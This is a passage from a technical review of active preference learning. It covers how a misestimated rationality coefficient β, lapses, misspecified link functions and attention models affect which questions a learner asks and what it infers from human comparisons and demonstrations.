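The third proposition is the most important, and the 148-to-1 example illustrates it. The first two are not quite true as stated. For the first, suppose a user's true weights on speed and height are 0.6 and 0.8, and the user correctly picks the faster of two movements that differ only by one unit of speed. With β = 1, this answer has a probability of 65% under the true weights but 73% under weights of 1 and 0, so the true weights do not have the highest likelihood. However, the true weights always give a correct answer a probability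 of at least 50%, so a correct answer is never strong evidence against them. The proof of the second proposition compares only β = 0 with the limit of very large β, and between these extremes confidence can fall slightly as β rises.

The advice to err on the side of a low β when no good estimate is available is sound for interpreting a fixed set of answers. But the simulations behind it used five random questions, so they could not show how much is lost by asking far too many questions or choosing contrasts that are far too large.

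### Right and wrong β in each role

Ghosal and colleagues next let the learner use information gain to choose which type of feedback to request. They tested all four combinations of correct and assumed β for selection and inference. Whether a correct β mattered more for selection or for inference depended on how the assumed value was wrong.

| Real β | Assumed β | Where a correct β mattered most |
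|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, comparisons 10, stops 1 | 1 for all | Selection |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 for all | Inference |
| Comparisons most reliable, all types below the assumed value | Too high for all | Selection, with inference more important than in the first row |

In the first row, a learner with the default β asks for demonstrations that are close to random and misses the excellent comparisons. In the second row, it mostly asks for demonstrations whichever β it uses to select questions. The default β does its harm afterwards, when the learner treats the demonstrations as ten times more reliable than they are.

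Even when all types of feedback have the same β, which type is most informative depends on the value of β. When β is high, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons because the user picks from a huge number of possible paths. When β is low, the user often demonstrates a path that reveals little about the rewards. Comparisons are then more informative because they can leave out such paths.

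Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of using wrong β values for selection only. Their learner chooses both which pair of responses to ask about and which of 20 simulated teachers to ask. The teachers' real β values lay between 0 and 2, and for selection the researchers added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each. The quality of the resulting decisions hardly changed, which fits the second row of the table, where overestimates do harm mainly through inference. They did not test underestimates.

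### Seven users

The user study by Ghosal and colleagues had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each saw five sets of rewards in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each set. The rewards stayed on the screen, so participants were following a stated goal rather than expressing their own preferences.

The researchers made demonstrations hard on purpose. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant did not press a key in time. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps of each path were on each colour.

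For each set of rewards, the researchers fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four and compared the result with the default of 1. Fitting β lowered regret with demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), because participants were nearly always right. The largest improvement came when the learner chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). Each participant completed five of the 35 trials, and trials by the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are too small if the tests treated all 35 as independent.

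This is good evidence, for a small study, that a learner should know which type of feedback a person gives reliably. It provides no evidence about near ties. The active learner chose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison, and the comparisons were so easy that a wrong β could do little damage. This work does not test how much a wrong β harms a learner that picks hard comparisons for real people.

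### Estimating β

Ghosal and colleagues fitted β through calibration, in which the user gives feedback on rewards that the learner already knows. In the simulations, this took five pieces of feedback on each of four sets of rewards. When the utility difference d is known, one comparison provides d²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about β. This is the formula for a single weight with d in place of the contrast, so the best calibration questions are again those that people answer correctly 92% of the time, and near ties provide almost no information.

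Even with ideal questions, 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about 34% of β, and reducing it to 10% takes about 230. A rough estimate may be enough, since being off by a third does far less harm than being off by a factor of five.

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration has a more basic weakness, which is that it requires teaching someone a known reward function. A person who reliably follows a rule about coloured tiles may still be unsure which of two holidays they would enjoy more.

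Repeating questions avoids this because it uses the person's own preferences. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's risky choices are about 75–85% consistent. If two answers to the same question agree 80% of the time, the person picks the better option 89% of the time, and β times the utility difference is about 2.1. Repetition therefore measures this product for each question, without separating β from the utilities. But unlike fitting β to answers on many different questions, it doesn't count errors in the utility formula, such as a missing feature, as noise.

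A third approach estimates β and the utilities together. Chen and Liu do this for one person's choices between lotteries, after fixing the utilities of the lowest and highest payoffs at 0 and 1. They also require the utility function to rise with money at a decreasing rate, which adds information when there are few answers.

Comparing several respondents requires no such convention if they share the same utilities. *Relatively Rational* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Santos-Rodriguez, 2024) shows that the ratios between their β values are then identifiable without calibration data. If Ann picks A over B 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so Ann's β is about twice Ben's. These percentages don't determine whether the β values are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10.

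### Unequal reliability or unequal preferences?

Knowing these ratios can reverse a conclusion about which option is better. Suppose A and B differ by one unit of utility and the learner starts with even odds on which is better. Two people with a β of 0.5 pick A, and one with a β of 2 picks B. The log-odds that A is better are 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, so the odds are 2.7 to 1 that B is better. A learner that assumed β = 1 for all three people would get the same odds in favour of A.

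*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists several methods that estimate a separate reliability for each annotator. Some allow β to be negative, for annotators who consistently pick the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that this creates another ambiguity: reversing the sign of every β and every utility leaves the predictions unchanged. To resolve it, the learner needs an additional assumption, such as that most annotators mean well.

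If people's preferences may also differ, their choices no longer determine the ratios between their values of β. Suppose one traveller's choices imply weights of −0.05 on a minute and −0.25 on a pound, while another's imply −0.10 and −0.50. The second may be twice as reliable, or may care twice as much about both time and money. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* tries to separate these two differences statistically, in response to researchers who argued that people differ mainly in scale (β). Hess and Rose reply in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that such models cannot do this. When the models fit the data better, it is because they allow a more flexible distribution of the products of β and the weights.

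The distinction matters when a program adds up people's utilities, because it is a mistake to count the second traveller's preferences as twice as strong if they are only more reliable. It does not matter for predicting choices or putting a price on time, since both travellers value half an hour at £6.

### When β changes with the question or over time

One person's β can also vary. Liu and colleagues let it depend on the topic, since an annotator may know more about music than about economics. They applied this model to 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds scored language models' responses. To make β identifiable, they set it to 1 for every group on the first topic. Fixing it for one group would have been enough, because all the groups share one set of weights in the model. Fixing it for the other 13 amounts to assuming that the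 groups are equally reliable on that topic. If they are not, the estimates for other topics will be wrong too.

The learner then chose both the questions and the groups, and the resulting reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each prompt. Its choices had an average human score of about 69.7, compared with 68.7 to 69.3 for those of a model trained on random selections. The improvement is modest, and the experiment does not show how much of it depends on getting β right.

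Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for each answer. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner uses

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how steeply β falls around it. In their main tests, three-quarters of the simulated annotators' choices favoured the biased response. If the formula gives biased choices a β of 0.1 and the others 0.9, three biased choices count for 0.3 and one unbiased choice for 0.9, so the minority prevails. The trained models did prefer unbiased responses more often. But the method relies on the language model to judge which answers are suspect. This suits questions with a correct answer better than near ties between options that are a matter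 of taste.

β can also change with what people are trying to achieve. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses a task in which people choose between two options with uncertain rewards and have either one or six choices left. Their choices were more variable with six left, and the fitted noise was higher. People who have choices left may have good reason to try the option that looks worse, to find out more about it. A β calibrated on single choices would then be too high for a setting in which people can still experiment.

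Practice can have the opposite effect and raise β. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates respondents whose noise at question t is proportional to 1/√t. When the noise affected only the answers, active learning performed much better than random questions, partly because there was less noise overall. With such respondents, a learner that assumes their average β throughout will give too much weight to early answers and too little to later ones. It will also ask its narrowest early questions when respondents are least able to answer them.

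## When the noise has the wrong form

When only β is wrong, another value would describe the respondent correctly, but no value of β describes lapses, which are errors people make through inattention or a slip such as pressing the wrong button. The logit model predicts that errors almost disappear when one option is far better, whereas a lapse is as likely on an easy question as on a near tie.

Suppose again that a robot's user either likes speed (a weight of +1) or dislikes it (−1), that β is 1, and that the robot shows two movements that differ by 6 m/s. Under the model, the user answers wrongly about once in 400 questions, so if the user presses the wrong button, the learner shifts the odds against the truth by a factor of e⁶, or about 403.

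Suppose the learner knows that this user answers 4% of questions at random. Half of the random answers are wrong, so the total error rate is 0.96 × 0.25% + 2% = 2.2%, and the same slip shifts the odds by 97.8/2.2, or about 44 to 1. With this lapse rate, no single answer can shift the odds by more than 49 to 1 (98/2), however large the utility difference. Later answers can correct the mistake. With questions at a utility difference of 1, this takes about 14 answers on average if the learner ignores lapses and 9 if it allows for them.

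Lapses also distort the estimated size of a weight. The table shows the weight a learner that assumes β = 1 and no lapses would estimate from unlimited answers if the true weight is 1.

| Feature contrast | Right answers without lapses | Right answers with 4% random answers | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.4% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 0.95 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 90.0% | 0.92 |
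| 6 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 0.63 |

Ignoring lapses is therefore most harmful on easy questions, while overestimating β is most harmful on questions closer to a tie, where people make many more mistakes that the learner can misinterpret.

Lowering β does not solve the problem. With a β of 0.63, the model matches the user's error rate at a contrast of 6, but it predicts 65% correct answers at a contrast of 1, where the user gets 72%.

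Lapses also change which questions are worth asking. When 4% of answers are random, the Fisher information falls by 22% at a contrast of 2.4 but by 90% at a contrast of 6. The best question for measuring a single weight becomes one the user answers correctly 88% of the time, rather than 92%.

### Why selection makes the form matter more

A wrong noise model affects an active learner twice, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025). With random questions, by contrast, some errors in the model cancel out.

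The link function is the curve that turns a utility difference into the probability of an answer. In the logit model it is the logistic curve, and with 4% random answers it is a similar curve that runs from 2% to 98%. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved that a learner with the wrong link function can still find the right ratios between the weights, given enough answers, although it may get their overall size wrong. For a traveller, the estimated price of an hour would therefore be correct.

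The result depends on three conditions. The answer must depend on the question only through the utility difference. The learner must minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) loss with a proper minimum, which logit estimation normally satisfies. The learner must also draw its questions at random from a suitably symmetric distribution, meaning that among questions with the same utility difference, the average contrast on each feature is a linear function of that difference. Normally distributed contrasts meet this last condition.

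For any weights the learner might fit, we can group the questions by their true utility difference. All the questions in a group have the same answer probabilities and the loss is convex, so replacing the fitted utility differences in each group with their average cannot make the fit worse. If the symmetry condition holds and the order of the options is random, these averages are proportional to the true utility differences. Weights in the true ratios can produce the same values, so no other ratios can fit better.

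Questions chosen by an active learner may not meet the symmetry condition. Suppose a user's weights on speed and height are both 1, and the user answers 4% of questions at random. Half the questions compare movements that differ only in speed, by 6 units, and the other half compare movements that differ only in height, by 1 unit. A learner that favours one-feature questions could produce such a set. According to the table, the learner would estimate weights of 0.63 for speed and 0.95 for height, making height seem 50% more important than speed. The condition fails because the average speed contrast is 6 among questions with a utility difference of 6, but 0, instead of the required 1, among those with a difference of 1.

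The theorem also does not cover noise that depends on which features differ. Suppose the weights are again both 1 and there are no lapses, but height is hard to judge, so β is 0.5 when the movements differ in height and 1 when they differ only in speed. Random movements nearly always differ in both, so β is almost always 0.5 and the learner gets the ratio of the weights right.

An active learner might instead combine a question about speed alone with a trade-off between the two features. From the speed question, it correctly infers a weight of 1 on speed. If the trade-off sets 2 units of speed against 1 of height, the learner estimates a weight of 1.5 on height. If it sets 1 unit of speed against 2 of height, the estimate is 0.75. The same user therefore seems to care more about height or more about speed, depending on which trade-off the learner picked.

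### Simulated respondents who break the assumptions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compares random questions with two active methods. One is a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, and the other uses information gain. Every learner fitted a weighted sum of features to up to 50 answers, then predicted 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated respondents and broke three assumptions in turn.

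| Assumption | Simulated respondent | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | Weights change once, 5 features | Information gain often overtakes random questions after the change |
| | Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often similar or worse |
| The utility formula is right | Decision tree, few features | Similar or worse |
| | Decision tree, many features | Information gain slightly better after 30 questions |
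| | Weighted sum with a few interactions between features | Better |
| | Uses many features that the learner cannot see | Little difference |
| Answers have little noise | Random error in the utility difference | Information gain better even with much noise, uncertainty sampling only with little |
| | Weights vary from question to question | Little difference unless the variation is small |

Active selection does worst when preferences change late and there are many features. Both kinds of learner keep the outdated answers, but the active learner also uses them to choose its next questions. The researchers suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight. This helps only if the designer expects preferences to change, since otherwise it throws away good data.

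The last two rows differ partly in the form of the noise. If the weights vary from question to question, the resulting error in the utility difference grows with the feature contrasts, as noise does in Shubatt and Yang's model. A learner that chooses questions by information gain without accounting for this will overrate questions with large contrasts.

The two rows also differ in the amount of noise. If each feature takes values from 1 to 10 with equal probability, the same noise setting σ disturbs the utility difference about four times as much when it applies to the weights as when it applies to the answer. Part of the apparent disadvantage of varying weights may therefore come from noisier answers.

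### How much harm does a small error do?

Two studies of robots that learn from demonstrations seem to disagree about how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating their control over chance. When the learner treated such a person as noisily rational, with a β of 10, it could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

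In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner assumes that the person considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. More demonstrations would only strengthen this conclusion.

Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. A correctly modelled bias could even make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. The behaviour of drivers who planned only three steps ahead varied with the reward function, and it provided about one of the two bits needed to identify that function. Comparisons have a similar property, since a respondent who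 never errs reveals which option is better but not by how much.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, 2022) asked whether small errors in the model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the learned rewards. They measured the gap between assumed and real behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the model underestimates the log-probability of what people do. They proved that an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a very large error when actions are continuous, such as the force on a steering wheel. However, the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

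Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that, for both the real person and the model, the log-probability of every action curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c as a function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence, so the bound tightens steadily as the model improves.

This condition is hard to meet with comparisons. For a logit question about a single weight, the curvature is x²p(1 − p), the same as the Fisher information. If the true weight is 1, c can be at most 0.44 for a contrast of 2.4 and 0.0025 for a near tie with a contrast of 0.1. The bound on the squared error for the near tie is therefore at least 800 times the divergence. Lapses break the condition altogether, because the log-probability of a wrong answer levels off as the question gets easier instead of continuing to curve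 downwards.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play to a model of the recorded play, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. This is good evidence that a better model helps, but the researchers followed one direct path towards the real behaviour and did not search for models that are close to the truth and still cause large errors.

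The two studies are compatible, because ignoring short-sightedness can be a large error in the model, while the more favourable theorem limits the damage from a small one. But neither learner chose its questions. The theorem uses the average divergence over the situations that people encounter, and an active learner determines that average by choosing what to ask. In the lapse example, the divergence of a model without lapses is 0.0002 at a contrast of 1 and 0.03 at a contrast of 6, about 140 times as much. A learner that asks mainly easy questions therefore makes the same model much less accurate for the data it collects.

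### Robust likelihoods

The simplest remedy for lapses is to include random answers in the noise model, which does little harm if the respondent never lapses. After one right answer at a contrast of 6, a learner that unnecessarily allows for 4% random answers assigns 97.8% probability to the correct sign of the weight, instead of 99.8%. The lapse rate is hard to estimate for one person. Someone who answers 4% of questions at random would have to answer about 130 questions this easy for a 95% chance of even one error. A designer would normally have to estimate the rate from many people's answers.

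A designer who does not know what kind of error to expect can use generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can reduce the influence of suspicious data. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses the same loss to select questions. Its version of information gain gives less weight to possible answers that would look like contamination, so the learner does not choose a question mainly for an answer it would then discount.

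They tried the method on four problems, including one in which a simulated agent answered ten questions about pairs of baskets of goods. For that problem, they used a power likelihood, which raises the probability of each answer to a power ω, here 0.6. The error was low when the model was right, when the data contained outliers, and when the noise had a different distribution from the one the model assumed.

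A power likelihood makes the learner more cautious, but it does not correct the form of the noise. With ω = 0.6, the slip at a contrast of 6 shifts the odds by 37 to 1 instead of 403 to 1. But an answer at a contrast of 1 shifts them by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under the logit model and 2.6 to 1 in the model with lapses. The learner therefore discounts answers to harder questions, even though lapses hardly affect those answers. With unlimited answers to the same questions, it also reaches the same wrong weights as before, because raising every probability to the same power does not change which weights fit best.

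The method that often worked best in the other three problems gives less weight to measurements far from the predicted value. It needs the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the measurement, so it is unsuitable for a choice between two options. In those three problems, choosing experiments robustly generally worked better than choosing them by ordinary information gain and only interpreting the data robustly.

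Robustness hurts performance when it is unnecessary. In a problem about drug concentrations, Barlas and colleagues set ω to 0.2 because half of the measurements in one scenario were likely to be outliers. When the model was right, the robust learner did worse than the ordinary one. A designer has to choose ω before seeing any data, and Barlas and colleagues note that there is still no method for choosing it in this setting.

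*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises such methods as ad hoc and instead proposes choosing the experiment that does best in the worst case. The resulting measure of information gain is based on a generalisation of mutual information, the quantity that ordinary information gain measures. Planning for the worst case makes sense when a bad experiment would have serious consequences, but it can be too cautious if the original model was nearly right.

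### Adding random or representative questions

Tang and colleagues propose asking questions that resemble those the learner will later have to answer. In their first experiment, the true relationship was y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise, but the learner fitted a straight line. If x runs from 0 to 4, for example, maximising ordinary information gain means measuring at the two ends, since these points determine the slope of a line most precisely. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the learner would fit a flat line at 1, with an average squared error of 2.13. With measurements spread evenly, it would fit a flat line at 2.33, and the error would be 0.36.

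Their first rule multiplies information gain by a score for how representative the selected questions are. In the curve experiment, it predicted better than both ordinary information gain and random selection. A second rule also tries to pick points where new data will push the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's error. This rule did best in all three experiments, even though in two of them it selected the least representative data of any method tested.

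The evidence for the second rule is mixed. When Barlas and colleagues tested it on a drug-concentration problem with outliers or the wrong noise distribution, its error was much higher than that of the other methods. An unfair comparison is unlikely to explain this, since the two papers share two authors. The rule more likely did poorly because Tang and colleagues designed it for cases where the formula for the average outcome is wrong, rather than the noise distribution.

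None of these experiments tests the simpler precaution of making a fixed share of the questions random. If a random question provides a quarter as much information as a selected one, making one question in five random reduces the total information by 15% when the model is right. In return, the learner can check its predictions against answers to questions that its model did not select. This seems a reasonable tradeoff when nobody has tested the noise model on the kind of question the learner selects, but no direct evidence shows what share is best.

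### Modelling what the respondent attends to

Errors can also depend on which features people notice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient, which can change from question to question. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contrasts, the log-odds of choosing the first option are

β₁w₁x₁ + β₂w₂x₂ + …

A coefficient of zero means that the person ignored that feature. This could describe the survey respondents who look only at price, but the learner cannot separate each β from its weight using choices alone. It therefore needs another source of information about attention, which Merker and colleagues obtain by telling people what to focus on.

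Their robot first learns from demonstrations. Existing methods then sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its beliefs about the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. With these starting beliefs, information gain automatically favours questions about the neglected features. The robot can also name these features before each question and ask the person to concentrate on them. It then sets β to zero for all the others.

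In simulations with a robot arm that carried a utensil or a cup of coffee, the new starting beliefs improved the reward from the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain. The explanations helped less consistently. When the person had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how much it matters relative to the others. The total length of the weight vector was also limited, so the other weights shrank as the estimated weight on the named feature grew.

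Merker and colleagues then ran a user study in which 12 people answered questions about the coffee task. After ten questions, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned rewards (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found questions with explanations easier and less demanding, though they did not significantly prefer them overall. As in several earlier studies, the researchers told participants what the robot was supposed to do. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so mistakes in that list could not affect the result.

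The method depends on people following the instruction. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. Suppose a user gives equal weight to the cup's distance from people and from a laptop. The robot asks the user to focus on people, then shows two movements. The first is 1 unit better on distance from people but 2 units worse on distance from the laptop. With β = 1, a user who follows the instruction picks the first movement 73% of the time. A user who still considers the laptop picks it only 27% of the time, so the robot would conclude that this user wants the cup closer to people.

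Information gain does not prevent such questions, because the attention model treats the difference in distance from the laptop as irrelevant. Restricting the robot to pairs that differ almost only in the named feature would avoid the mistake, but the robot would then learn nothing about the trade-off from the answers. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected features, but do not specify when or how quickly to do so.
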